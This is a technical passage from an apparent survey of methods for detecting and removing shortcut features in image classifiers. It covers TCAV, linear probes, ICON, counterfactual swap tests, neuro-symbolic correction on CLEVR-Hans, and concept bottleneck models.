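Suppose a change into the target class counts as +1 and a change out of it as −1. If there are 60 changes each way, the average effect is (60 − 60)/1,000 = 0, even though the model uses colour. We would expect this pattern from a network that treats grey as evidence for the class, because adding grey moves scenes into the class and removing it moves them out. The developer should therefore report the effects of adding and removing grey separately. Recording the change in predicted probability also helps, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 is a large effect even though the predicted class stays the same.

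The flip rate of a sound model is rarely exactly zero. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added a small patch to 9,000 photographs of things other than cars. A network that had learned the patch as a shortcut for "automobile" changed its prediction on 33.5% of them, while a clean network did so on 1.2%. Further training on counterexamples, which showed the patch on other objects with their true labels, reduced the first network's flip rate to about 10%. Training on the same images and labels without the patch left the rate 14.6 points higher, so roughly 9 points of the improvement came from the extra training alone. Without this control, the whole improvement would have appeared to come from the correction.

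Researchers need an image-generating model to edit real photographs in this way. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) used one to test networks that detect fluid around the lungs. The shortcut was the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam entered from the patient's front or back. Sicker patients are more often X-rayed lying down, which determines the view. The flip rate rose from 11% to 47% across ten networks trained with an increasingly strong link between view and disease. The usual score for ranking ill patients above healthy ones stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images, so it was a poor indicator of this reliance.

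Some of those flips may come from flaws in the edits. When Xing and colleagues evaluated the image generator, they used separate classifiers to check whether each edit had changed only its target. The classifier for lung fluid agreed with the original diagnosis on 72.6% of images after a change of view, compared with 82.7% after a change of age. The classifier makes mistakes of its own, but the difference suggests that changing the view sometimes altered the signs of disease. When that happens, it is reasonable for the prediction to change. One way to estimate the problem is to pass images through the generator without changing any attribute and count the flips. Delzer and Bender describe the extreme case, in which an edit changes the prediction by adding barely visible noise, without altering any property a person would recognise.

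A network that gives the same answer to every image passes the swap test perfectly. To rule this out, the developer can also edit the valid evidence, for example by turning the large cube into a sphere, and check that the prediction changes correctly. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses two numbers for similar pairs, in which a small edit turns a harmful sample into a harmless one. The first is the share of pairs where the model's two predictions differ, and the second is the share where both are correct. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of pairs where the model labels the harmful sample harmless and the harmless one harmful.

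### Sensitivity along a concept direction

When nobody can edit the attribute convincingly, a concept direction offers a substitute. Kim and colleagues called their method "testing with concept activation vectors", or TCAV. It needs example images of the concept and access to the network's gradients. Write *a*(*x*) for the activations of input *x* in a hidden layer, *h* for the rest of the network up to the score of one class, and *v* for the concept direction. The sensitivity of the output to the concept is

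$$S(x)=\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v,$$

and the *TCAV score* is the share of inputs for which it is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X: S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}.$$

The score is the fraction of inputs for which *S* is positive, so it depends on the sign of *S* but not its size. A network with an *S* of 0.001 for each of ten images scores 1.0. A network with an *S* of 5 for six of those images and −5 for the other four scores only 0.6, although it responds thousands of times more strongly.

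*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde et al., 2023) trained three standard networks on photographs in which a timestamp served as a shortcut for one class. It then measured their accuracy on test photographs without the timestamp and on test photographs that all had it.

| Network | Accuracy without timestamp | Accuracy with timestamp | Drop | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 68.7% | 43.5% | 25.2 points | 0.63 |
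| EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9% | 53.2% | 20.7 points | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points | 1.00 |

The network with the largest drop has the TCAV score closest to neutral, and using TCAV to decide which of the three networks to correct first would give exactly the wrong order.

A score of 0.5 is neutral and is the target for an ignored concept. Almost any network keeps small accidental sensitivities, but if a concept plays no consistent part in the decision, they should be positive about as often as negative. A score of 0 means that adding the concept never raises the output, usually because the network treats the concept as evidence against the class. Dreyer and colleagues found scores of 0.21 to 0.37 for shirt collars in a task about blond hair, where collars and blond hair rarely occurred together.

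To check the neutral value in practice, *Explaining Explainability* (2024) recommends also computing the score for directions found from random sets of images and testing whether the concept's scores differ from those. The average score for random directions is often very close to 0.5. Because a direction found once may be meaningless, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically with 500 random sets, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from 0.5.

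A corrected network that scores 0.5 may still rely on the concept. Strong positive sensitivities on half the images and strong negative ones on the other half also give 0.5, just as 60 flips each way gave an average of zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a correction that works so well that every sensitivity is exactly zero gives a score of 0 instead of 0.5, because no sensitivity is positive. They also show that the score is least stable near neutral. More example images make the direction more precise, but a sensitivity near zero can still change sign between runs.

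Their remedy replaces each yes-or-no vote with Φ(*S*/τ), where τ is the uncertainty in *S* that comes from estimating the direction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity of zero then counts as 0.5, and a sensitivity of two standard errors counts as 0.98. This score is steadier, but because it divides by τ, it still measures confidence in the sign, and a tiny positive sensitivity counts as nearly 1 if it is estimated precisely. To measure size, one can average the raw sensitivities, as *CEBaB* (2022) does for language models. Raw values depend on the scale of the activations, so they are hard to compare between networks.

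### Decodable is not the same as used

If a simple classifier can separate a layer's activations on inputs with the concept from those on inputs without it, the concept can be decoded from that layer. This doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, *s* for shape and *c* for colour, and the output equals *s*. A classifier trained on this layer (a *linear probe*) can read the colour perfectly from *c*, even though changing *c* never changes the output. The gradient of the output is (1, 0) and the true colour direction is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is correctly 0.

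However, the direction has to be estimated from data. If most of the grey objects in the example images are also cubes, then images with grey also differ in shape from images without it, and the estimated direction tilts towards shape. If the estimate is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity becomes 0.6 for every image and the TCAV score is 1.0, even though the network ignores colour.

Rane and colleagues produced this false alarm in a real network. They took a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without the microscope-lens artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on the artefact. They then tested the unchanged network on sets of images in which the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the artefact rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total over all concepts. Two versions of the TCAV score stayed high and moved erratically.

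They also cite photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties occur almost only on men. The directions for "beard" and "necktie" are nearly the same, and moving a generated face towards "necktie" also adds facial hair.

### Testing many concepts together

*ICON decomposition*, which Rane and colleagues introduced in August 2026, deals with correlated concepts by scoring them jointly. It needs the activations of a layer for a few hundred images, with every concept annotated. The correct label goes into the list as one more concept, standing in for valid evidence that nobody has annotated. The calculation has three steps:

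1. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract both from the data and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1%.
2. Work out how much of the layer's variance each combination of concepts explains.
3. Divide that amount among the concepts in the combination, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later concept gets credit only for what it adds.

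The result is a share for each concept and a remainder σ² that the supplied concepts do not explain:

$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma^2=1.$$

For a skin-cancer network trained without the lens artefact, ICON assigned the artefact a share of less than 1% in the last two layers, however strongly it correlated with melanoma in the test images. As the proportion of training melanomas with the artefact increased from 0% to 90% across networks, the artefact's share of the explained part of the output rose from about zero to 43%. In simulated images with known answers, ICON's error in the layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. On the output itself, one standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON.

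Any importance score is worth testing against planted shortcuts. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block for each class to between 0% and 100% of the training images. As networks came to rely on the block, scores for the real concepts in the images should have fallen. Across two data sets, scores from the paper's proposed method followed this pattern reliably, but scores from three versions of a concept bottleneck model did not.

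Rane and colleagues then used ICON on two medical questions whose answers nobody knew. In one, a network had to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older adults. It reached 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. According to ICON, the output depended mainly on sex, and the label explained almost nothing more. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it picked out the label and several health measures too, which left open whether the network had found a real sign of drinking. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so about two thirds of its advantage over guessing had depended on sex. The remaining 3.3 points could come from a weak but real sign of drinking or from another shortcut.

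The other network predicts age, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the network's output to age itself and less than 1% to the other concepts it selected, including the date of the scan. The probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. On the six resampled test sets, breaking an attribute's link with age changed the error by at most 0.07 years, which was not statistically significant. A more sensitive statistical test found slight dependence on three attributes, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

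The remaining 22% of the variation in predicted age was unexplained. It may come from concepts missing from the list, or from listed concepts that the network encodes in a way a linear method cannot detect. ICON cannot distinguish between these two causes. In the hidden layers of the skin-cancer networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more. This measure is a useful warning that a list of concepts may be very incomplete, which neither probes nor TCAV provide.

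ICON's protection against false alarms can also make it miss a real shortcut. ICON gives shared variance to the strongest concept by convention, since which of two correlated concepts it belongs to cannot be determined from the data. If grey and the correct label coincide in nearly every image, ICON can attribute grey's influence to the label. The images therefore need to include enough exceptions. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming whatever ICON flags with a targeted test.

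### Searching for attributes that nobody has named

These tests cover only attributes that someone has named or a search has found, so a network can pass all of them and still rely on some other attribute.

One way to extend the list is to run something like a swap test on a large collection of learned directions. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) does this and ranks the directions by how many predictions they flip. For the class "freight car", rail tracks and graffiti ranked second and third, behind valid evidence. Graffiti was a known shortcut, but the tracks were a new find. Flips counted inside the network also need to be checked on edited images. For "fireboat", one direction produced 309 flips inside the network, but only 4 still occurred when the researchers edited the images themselves, compared with 92 of 444 for a jet of water. The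 automatic names need checking too. The direction named "tracks" stood for a view down the rails, and edits along it often left no freight car in the picture.

Vitry and colleagues start from the network's mistakes instead. Their method needs ordinary class labels for a held-out set of images, but no labels for backgrounds, colours or other suspected shortcuts. For each class, they cut patches from the images that the network assigns to that class and split the patches' activations into about ten concept vectors. The split allows no negative amounts, so each concept is either present to some degree or absent.

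For every misclassified image, they then compute which small change to the activations would best correct the error:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L.$$

Here *L* is the loss for the correct label and *d* is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. The researchers check which concepts this *gradient probe* switches on or off, and give concept *k* the score

$$S_k=\tfrac12\left(E_k^{\text{FN}}+E_k^{\text{FP}}\right).$$

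The first term covers images of the class that the network missed. It is the share in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches the concept off. The second term covers images that the network wrongly put in the class, and is the share switched off minus the share switched on. If the step switches "sea" on in a net 70% of missed waterbirds and off in a net 50% of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, the score is the average of the two, 0.60.

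The reasoning is that a misclassified waterbird still has its bill and feet, so the missing cue was probably the water. On Waterbirds, the concepts that scored above 0.55 were, as expected, mostly background, which filled more than 80% of their most typical patches on average. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy, as already described, whereas suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts lowered it slightly, from 45.9% to 43.7%. This control shows that the network had been using these particular directions.

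The method needs enough mistakes to learn from, and it works less well when an attribute is spread over the image. In the photographs of faces, no flagged concept had a correlation with gender above 0.4, and one seemed to stand for long hair. The search also produced false alarms, flagging one or two concepts on average in networks trained on coloured digits without any colour shortcut.

The search also missed a known shortcut. In the biased version of the coloured digits, each digit had its own colour, and the search generally recovered the colours. But it never flagged a concept for the nines, which were grey, in ten runs with three kinds of held-out data. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the network treats grey as the default and hardly encodes it, which would leave little for the search to find in the activations. A swap test could still have checked for grey, but only if someone had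 thought to test that colour.

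## Forbidding an attribute in a symbolic description of a scene

A network can first convert an image into a table, with a row for each object and a column for each attribute value, and then classify the table without any further access to the image. A developer who has confirmed that the network relies on grey can mask the grey column and leave the "cube" column alone. A mask over pixels can't separate the two attributes this way.

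Stammer and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2021 and presented it as the first to accept corrections on both the image and the concepts. Their experiment was early and used artificial images, but it directly tested a ban on a named attribute, and researchers still use its data sets.

### From an image to a table

The first half of the system is a detector based on Slot Attention, a method for splitting an image into objects. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. The detector also keeps ten vectors called slots, enough for the largest scenes, and compares every slot with every location in the grid:

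$$B=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{k(F)\,q(S)^{\top}}{\sqrt{D'}}\right)$$

*F* holds the features, *S* holds the slots, and *k* and *q* are learned linear maps into a space with *D′* dimensions. The softmax runs over the slots, so the slots' shares of each location add up to one. If one slot takes 90% of a location, the other nine split the remaining 10%. The detector then updates each slot from the locations where its share is large, and runs this cycle three times. By the end, each object in the scene should have its own slot.

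A small output network reads each object's attributes from its slot. The scenes contain two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours, so each object becomes a row of 15 cells plus three coordinates for its position. Stammer and colleagues kept only the most likely value for size, shape and colour, so one of the eight colour cells is 1 and the rest are 0.

The second half of the system is a Set Transformer, a network designed for unordered collections, and it classifies the table. Swapping two rows does not change the scene, so it should not change the class.

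To score the cells by importance, the system uses an explanation method called integrated gradients. The method starts from a table of zeros, fills in all the cells gradually, and averages the sensitivity of the class score to each cell along the way:

$$\text{IG}_j(z)=z_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha$$

Here *z* is the finished table, $z_j$ is one of its cells, and *g* is the score for the class. Added over all cells, these values equal the difference between the class score for the full table and the score for the empty one. Stammer and colleagues kept only positive importance, which is evidence for the class, so the explanation for a cell is $\hat e_j=\max(\text{IG}_j,0)$. (Their printed formula has "min", but their text describes the positive part.)

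The system also links the explanation back to the image. For each object with at least one sufficiently important cell, it displays a heat map of the slot's share of every location. A person can then see the objects and, next to them, the attributes that the classifier relied on.

### One scene, worked through

Take a scene with a large grey cube and a large red cylinder. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, and would give it 0.05 for an empty table. The importance of the cells then has to add up to 0.90, for example like this:

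| Object | Size | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | large: 0.10 | grey: 0.40 | cube: 0.10 |
| Cylinder | large: 0.10 | red: 0.00 | cylinder: 0.20 |

The rule "never use grey" becomes a mask *A* with a 1 in the grey cell of every row and a 0 everywhere else. Squaring the masked importance gives the penalty:

$$\sum_j (A_j\,\hat e_j)^2=(1\times0.40)^2=0.16$$

Training lowers this penalty by making grey less important. At an importance of 0.10 the penalty is 0.01, and at zero it disappears. The ordinary task loss still trains the classifier to predict the correct class, so the classifier has to rely on unmasked cells, such as "large", "cube" and "cylinder".

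If a classifier had relied on shape from the start, grey would have no importance and there would be no penalty. The loss therefore distinguishes a shape model from a colour model, which no mask could do in the three-pixel example.

In the actual experiment, Stammer and colleagues used a close variant, the squared-gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues had designed for pixels. They applied it to the cells of the table with a weight of 20. If the gradient for grey is 0.4, the penalty before weighting is again 0.16. Squaring the plain gradient also penalises the classifier for treating grey as evidence against a class, which a penalty on positive importance alone would miss.

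### The scope of a rule

The complete training objective has room for both kinds of feedback:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i r(A_i^v,\hat e_i^h)+(1-\lambda)\sum_i r(A_i^s,\hat e_i^g)$$

The second term compares the heat map for image *i*, $\hat e_i^h$, with a mask over the image, $A_i^v$. The third term compares the importance of the table's cells, $\hat e_i^g$, with a mask over the table, $A_i^s$. The number λ sets the balance between them. For negative feedback, the function *r* penalises importance on cells a person has forbidden, and for positive feedback it measures the squared difference from the importance the person wants. In their experiments, Stammer and colleagues assumed that the detector worked almost perfectly and corrected only the classifier, so they did not use the heat-map term to correct the symbolic model.

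A person doesn't have to fill in the table mask for every image. The system builds it from rules with three possible scopes:

$$A_i^s=A_i^{\text{sample}}\lor A^{\text{class}}\lor A^{\text{all}}$$

- A rule for one sample corrects a single image, for example "ignore the colour of this cube".
- A rule for one class covers every training image with that label, for example "ignore colour in class 1".
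- A rule for all data covers the whole training set, for example "never use grey".

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the mask includes a cell if any rule marks it. A rule can also have a condition, such as "if an object is a small sphere, ignore its material". The system checks the condition against the table and marks only the cells the rule applies to.

Wider rules save work but are easier to get wrong. A ban on all colours would remove the grey shortcut, but it would also prevent the model from recognising any class whose definition includes a colour. Even a ban within one class is sometimes too wide. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class that requires a small metal cube and a small sphere of any material. Material matters for the cube but not for the sphere, so it would be wrong to keep or discard the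 attribute entirely. The paper's system, which classifies a scene using arguments built from earlier cases, combines attributes into units such as "small metal cube" and "small sphere" and then selects among them. A conditional rule over the table can make the same distinction.

### The CLEVR-Hans data sets

That example matches one of the classes that Stammer and colleagues had created to test their system. They started from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids that other researchers had designed for testing visual reasoning. Their smaller data set, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

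| Class | True rule | Shortcut in the training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images, the large cube has a random colour and the small sphere can be rubber or metal. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. An image can satisfy part of another class's rule, but never all of it. For instance, an image of class 2 may contain a large grey cube as long as it has no large cylinder.

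CLEVR-Hans7 keeps these three classes and adds four harder ones, which involve the positions and numbers of objects. One requires a small cyan object in front of two red objects, and in the training images the cyan object is always a cube. Another requires at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one. The other two depend on whether a scene has three spheres on its left side, three metal cylinders on its right side, or both. Four of the seven classes have shortcuts. The *CLEVR Hans* code repository stores the class rules for the unconfounded test set in a separate file from the rules for the training and validation sets.

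A global ban on grey is legitimate here because no true rule in either data set involves it. Banning colour altogether would rule out attributes the model needs, since class 3 depends on blue and yellow, and several of the additional classes depend on other colours.

### What the feedback achieved

Stammer and colleagues compared their system with an ordinary image network. For the ordinary network, the feedback was outlines of the objects named in the class rule, and training pushed its heat maps towards those outlines. For the symbolic model, the feedback was the true class rule, expressed as the cells that ought to be important, and training reduced the squared difference between this ideal explanation and the model's own. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation.

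| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.3% ± 0.3 | 84.5% ± 1.0 |
| Ordinary network with mask feedback | 70.8% ± 0.4 | 89.3% ± 0.3 |
| Symbolic model | 81.7% ± 3.1 | 91.0% ± 0.9 |
| Symbolic model with the true rules as feedback | 91.3% ± 3.1 | 95.0% ± 0.5 |

All four models scored at least 96% on the validation images, which contain the shortcuts.

On CLEVR-Hans3, masks made almost no difference. The data contained two shortcuts, but the network had a serious problem with only one of them, according to the results by class in Stammer and colleagues' appendix, which apparently come from single runs. The ordinary network classified only 12% of the class 1 test images correctly, with or without masks, while random guessing would get about 33%. It got 97% of class 2 right even without feedback, so it had hardly relied on the metal of the small sphere.

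Masks did help on CLEVR-Hans7. They raised the ordinary network's accuracy on class 1 from 43% to 73%, which accounts for nearly all of its overall gain. All the models also did better on class 1 than on CLEVR-Hans3. Stammer and colleagues suggest that large grey cubes appear more often in images of other classes when there are more classes and images, which makes grey a weaker predictor. This may also explain why the masks helped. They covered both the cube and the cylinder, which has no shortcut, and directing the network towards the cylinder may be enough when grey is only moderately useful. So a mask can reduce reliance on an inseparable shortcut if some of the valid evidence belongs to another object.

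The symbolic model did better than the ordinary network before it received any feedback. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to the table, which makes attributes such as material easier to use. But the table did not prevent the shortcut, and without feedback the symbolic model's average accuracy on class 1 was only 53%.

### The true rules compared with a single ban

The best results, 91.3% and 95.0%, came when the simulated user gave the complete solution by specifying, for every class, which attributes of which objects mattered. These results show that training can bring a classifier's reasons into line with a known rule, but this feedback is much more demanding to give than "never use grey".

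Someone who can write down the true rules may not need to train a classifier. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) writes the class rules as logic programs and runs them on the output of a similar detector. This method scored more than 98% on every part of CLEVR-Hans3 and more than 92% on CLEVR-Hans7. On CLEVR-Hans3, at least, running the rules worked better than training a network to agree with them.

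Some of the remaining errors in the corrected symbolic model came from the detector. When Stammer and colleagues gave the classifier the true attributes of every object, feedback with the true rules brought it close to perfect test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3.

They also measured how far the classifier's explanations were from the ideal ones on test images. Feedback reduced this error by 73% on CLEVR-Hans3 and 54% on CLEVR-Hans7. For the two classes that require counting objects, the reduction was only 29%, which they took as a sign that the Set Transformer counts poorly. These figures are weaker evidence than the test accuracy because training directly rewarded explanations that matched the ideal ones.

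The ban on grey was a separate experiment on CLEVR-Hans3, with one rule for all data. Stammer and colleagues have published the code for it, which uses the squared-gradient penalty. Their paper gives the accuracy for class 1 and for all classes together. The classes are equally large, so the average for the other two follows by arithmetic:

| Symbolic model | Class 1 | All classes | Average of classes 2 and 3 |
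|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 53.0% ± 9.6 | 81.7% ± 3.1 | 96.1% |
| Ban on grey | 83.5% ± 8.4 | 83.3% ± 6.5 | 83.1% |

The ban raised accuracy on class 1 by about 30 points, to roughly the 84% reported in the appendix for one run with the true rules. A single sentence about grey therefore seems to have corrected class 1 about as well as a full statement of the right reasons.

Accuracy over all classes rose by only 1.6 points, well within the spread between runs, because the other two classes lost about 13 points on average. Stammer and colleagues describe the overall gain as minor, but it is the average of a large gain and a large loss. In the appendix's run with the true rules as feedback, accuracy was 99% on class 2 and 100% on class 3.

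The loss is surprising because neither of those classes involves grey. The corrected classifier may have assigned scenes to class 1 too readily, which would raise its accuracy on class 1 and lower it on the others. The penalty may also have been too strong and disturbed training in some runs, which would fit the wide spread as well. A breakdown of the errors after the ban would help to decide between these explanations, but the published breakdowns cover only the feedback with the true rules. In either case, the ban seems to have caused *collateral damage*, where removing a forbidden concept also makes the model worse at using valid evidence.

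A classifier can also satisfy the ban and still rely on whether an object is grey. Exactly one colour cell in each object's row is 1, so an object that is none of the other seven colours must be grey. Suppose a classifier adds 0.4 to its score for class 1 when the cube is grey. It can produce the same preference by raising its baseline score by 0.4 and subtracting 0.4 when the cube is any of the other seven colours. The gradient on the grey cell is then zero, and so is the penalty, but recolouring the cube still changes the score as much as before. A swap test on the cube's colour would detect this.

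A ban on all eight colours in images of class 1 would discourage this workaround, at least with the plain-gradient penalty, which also counts cells whose value is 0. The model could still use colour in images of class 3. This is a good use for a class-level rule, but the published results for negative feedback cover only the global ban on grey.

Two other conditions made the task easier than a real correction would be. The feedback came from a simulated user who knew the true rules and made no mistakes. The detector had also learned from the original CLEVR images, with labels for every attribute of every object. Those images did not have the CLEVR-Hans shortcuts, so the detector could learn "grey" and "cube" as separate attributes. If it had learned only from images in which large cubes are always grey, it might have reported grey whenever it found a large cube, and a mask over the grey column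 would then not have referred to colour alone.

### Learning the table with fewer labels

Labelling every object takes a lot of work, especially for attributes such as colour. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) trained a detector on the 70,000 CLEVR training images, only a fraction of which had attribute labels. The detector learned from the unlabelled images by reconstructing them from its slots.

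| Images with labels | Size | Material | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.1% | 83.6% | 71.4% | 21.8% |
| 15% | 97.4% | 94.1% | 84.1% | 78.7% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 93.1% | 91.4% |

With 700 labelled images, the detector identified sizes and materials well but was only slightly better than chance at the eight colours. A ban on grey masks only what the detector labels as grey, so if it labels many grey cubes "cyan" or "brown", part of the shortcut remains in columns the mask doesn't cover.

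Poor colour detection can also prevent a program from finding valid rules. Tiwari and colleagues passed the tables to Popper, a program that searches for logical rules. One of their test rules was "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", which is also the definition of class 3. Popper could not find this rule when the detector had 1% of the labels, and the task became feasible only when the detector had about a quarter of them.

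In August 2026, the same three researchers, Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, reported results on the CLEVR-Hans data in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*. Their method gives each attribute its own section of an object's internal description and penalises correlations between the sections, which discourages the detector from mixing shape into its representation of colour. During training, it also moves capacity from attributes the detector has learned well to those it has learned less well. A separate program then learns logical rules from the finished tables, and its errors never affect the detector.

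This system received no instruction to ignore grey. On CLEVR-Hans3, it reached 97.0% on the unconfounded test set with labels for 5% of the images (450 images), and 98.4% with labels for 15%. On CLEVR-Hans7, it reached 87.6% and 89.1% with the same percentages of labels. With labels for only 1% of the images, it reached 71.2% on CLEVR-Hans3, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs, so the method was not reliable with that few labels. It also depended on a large pretrained image network. With a plainer network, labels for 15% of the images gave only 72.5% on CLEVR-Hans3.

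Tiwari and colleagues credit this resistance to shortcuts to separating the detector from the rule learner, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2021 system also used a separately trained detector and its classifier still relied on grey. The rule learner probably matters too. "A large cube and a large cylinder" already fits every training image of class 1 and no image of the other classes, so a program that searches for logical rules can separate the classes without adding "grey". A Set Transformer has no comparable bias towards leaving out unnecessary conditions. Two earlier systems that learn logical rules from fully labelled attributes, αILP and NEUMANN, also reached about 97.5% on CLEVR-Hans3 in the same comparison. A bias towards simpler rules would not help if the shortcut gave the simpler rule.

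On CLEVR-Hans7, some of the errors came from the rule learner. Even with the true attributes of every object, it reached only 93.6%.

### Learning the table without labels

A third approach, *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) from Stammer's research group, discovers concepts without attribute labels. Its detector divides each slot into blocks and learns to reconstruct images from them, which encourages different blocks to hold different attributes. A clustering program then groups similar values within each block, and each group becomes a concept with an arbitrary code such as "H5". A person can learn what H5 means from examples, or by swapping it into another object's description and viewing the reconstructed image.

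*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) used these concepts on the full CLEVR-Hans tasks, training three networks together. One network selects 12 concepts that help classify the image correctly, and a second selects misleading concepts. The third classifies the image from one of these selections, but is not given the source of the selection and may abstain. After training, only the helpful selector and the classifier are used.

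Trained on images that all contained the shortcuts, this system reached 94.2% on CLEVR-Hans3 and 92.2% on CLEVR-Hans7. A plain non-linear classifier on the same concepts reached 95.0% and 90.7%, so competition between the selectors gave no clear advantage at this stage. With 1% of images without the shortcuts added, about a hundred, the system reached 97.1% and 94.7%, ahead of the plain classifier's 94.8% and 92.7%.

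These results put the 2021 figures in perspective:

| System | What people supplied | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues | All attribute labels and a ban on grey | 83.3% | not reported |
| Stammer and colleagues | All attribute labels and the true rules, as feedback | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* | All attribute labels and the true rules, as programs | over 98% | over 92% |
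| Tiwari and colleagues | 15% of attribute labels | 98.4% | 89.1% |
| Turan and colleagues | No attribute labels | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| Turan and colleagues | No attribute labels, 1% of images without the shortcut | 97.1% | 94.7% |

The systems differ in their image networks and training procedures, so small differences between rows mean little. But several later systems did better on CLEVR-Hans3 without a ban than the first symbolic model did with one. A developer who can collect a hundred images in which the shortcut fails should probably try that first. A ban is still useful when such images are unavailable, or when there is so little competing evidence that even a better classifier relies on the shortcut.

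*Neural Concept Binder* tests that harder situation on a version of CLEVR-Hans3 in which each class depends on a single object. Class 1 requires a large cube, which is again always grey in training, and there is no cylinder as additional evidence. The classifier scored 99.2% on validation images and 79.3% on the unconfounded test set.

To ban grey in this system, a person first has to find the concepts that represent it. When a classifier learned to recognise large grey cubes, its explanation contained four concepts that a person identified as grey, one of which also covered red. The explanation did not contain "cube". Banning one of the four grey concepts would leave the other three available, and banning the mixed concept would also remove some information about red.

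Mistakes at this step can worsen results. In another experiment, on picture versions of Sudoku, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4 which concepts to merge or remove. It described the example images inconsistently and discarded useful concepts, which lowered the number of solved puzzles when many examples were available. Simulated human feedback increased the number solved.

The researchers tried two corrections for the grey shortcut on one trained model. Penalising the classifier for relying on the grey concepts considerably reduced the shortcut's effect. Setting those concepts to zero in every table and retraining the classifier worked better, and avoided having to balance a penalty against the task loss.

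## Deleting a concept from a concept bottleneck model

Setting a forbidden concept to zero is also the obvious correction for a concept bottleneck model. Its concept scorer gives the whole image numbers such as "beach: 0.9", and its final layer, which turns them into a prediction, is usually a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}_y=b_y+\sum_j w_{yj}\,\hat c_j$$

Here $\hat c_j$ is the score of concept *j*, $w_{yj}$ is its weight for class *y*, and $b_y$ is a baseline for the class. To delete a concept, a developer sets its weight to zero for every class. This requires no masks or training, but it often fails, and in some experiments the model did much worse afterwards.

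### Correcting one score or deleting the concept

Changing a single score while the model is in use, as in the bone-spur example, is a more modest correction. When Koh and colleagues supplied the true values of two of the ten concepts for the knee X-rays, the typical grading error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The correction applies only to the image being graded, and the model can make the same mistake on the next one.

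Suppose a model predicts "waterbird" whenever 2 × beach + 1 × hooked beak − 1 is positive. A gull on a beach scores 0.9 for "beach" and 0.8 for "hooked beak", which gives 1.6. A person can set the "beach" score to 0 for this photograph, but "beach" will still contribute most of the total for the next gull on a beach. Deleting the concept sets its weight to 0 for all photographs. The same gull then gets 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the model classifies it as a landbird on any background. This error occurs because the baseline of −1 and the small weight on "hooked beak" suited a model that could also use "beach".

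A bottleneck can give some protection against shortcuts even when no concept is deleted. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of 200 species onto new backgrounds, matching each species to its own kind of place in the training images and shuffling the places in the test images. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds, and the background predicts it poorly.

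The protection was far from complete, since the same kinds of bottleneck model had error rates of only 20% to 24% on the original photographs. All the concepts described birds, so there was no background concept to delete. The background had probably affected the scores of the bird concepts.

### Patches and words

People rarely label a shortcut in advance unless they already suspect it, so *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses models that need no concept labels for the training images. In these models, "beach" can appear as a separate concept that a person can find and delete.

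The experiments used two concept bottleneck models. PIP-Net learns between 100 and 200 visual concepts from the training images, and a person judges each one by the ten image patches that activate it most strongly. The other model, from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), uses an existing network that places images and text in a common space to score an image by its similarity to phrases such as "hooked seabird beak". Its final layer relied on roughly 10 to 30 phrases in these experiments.

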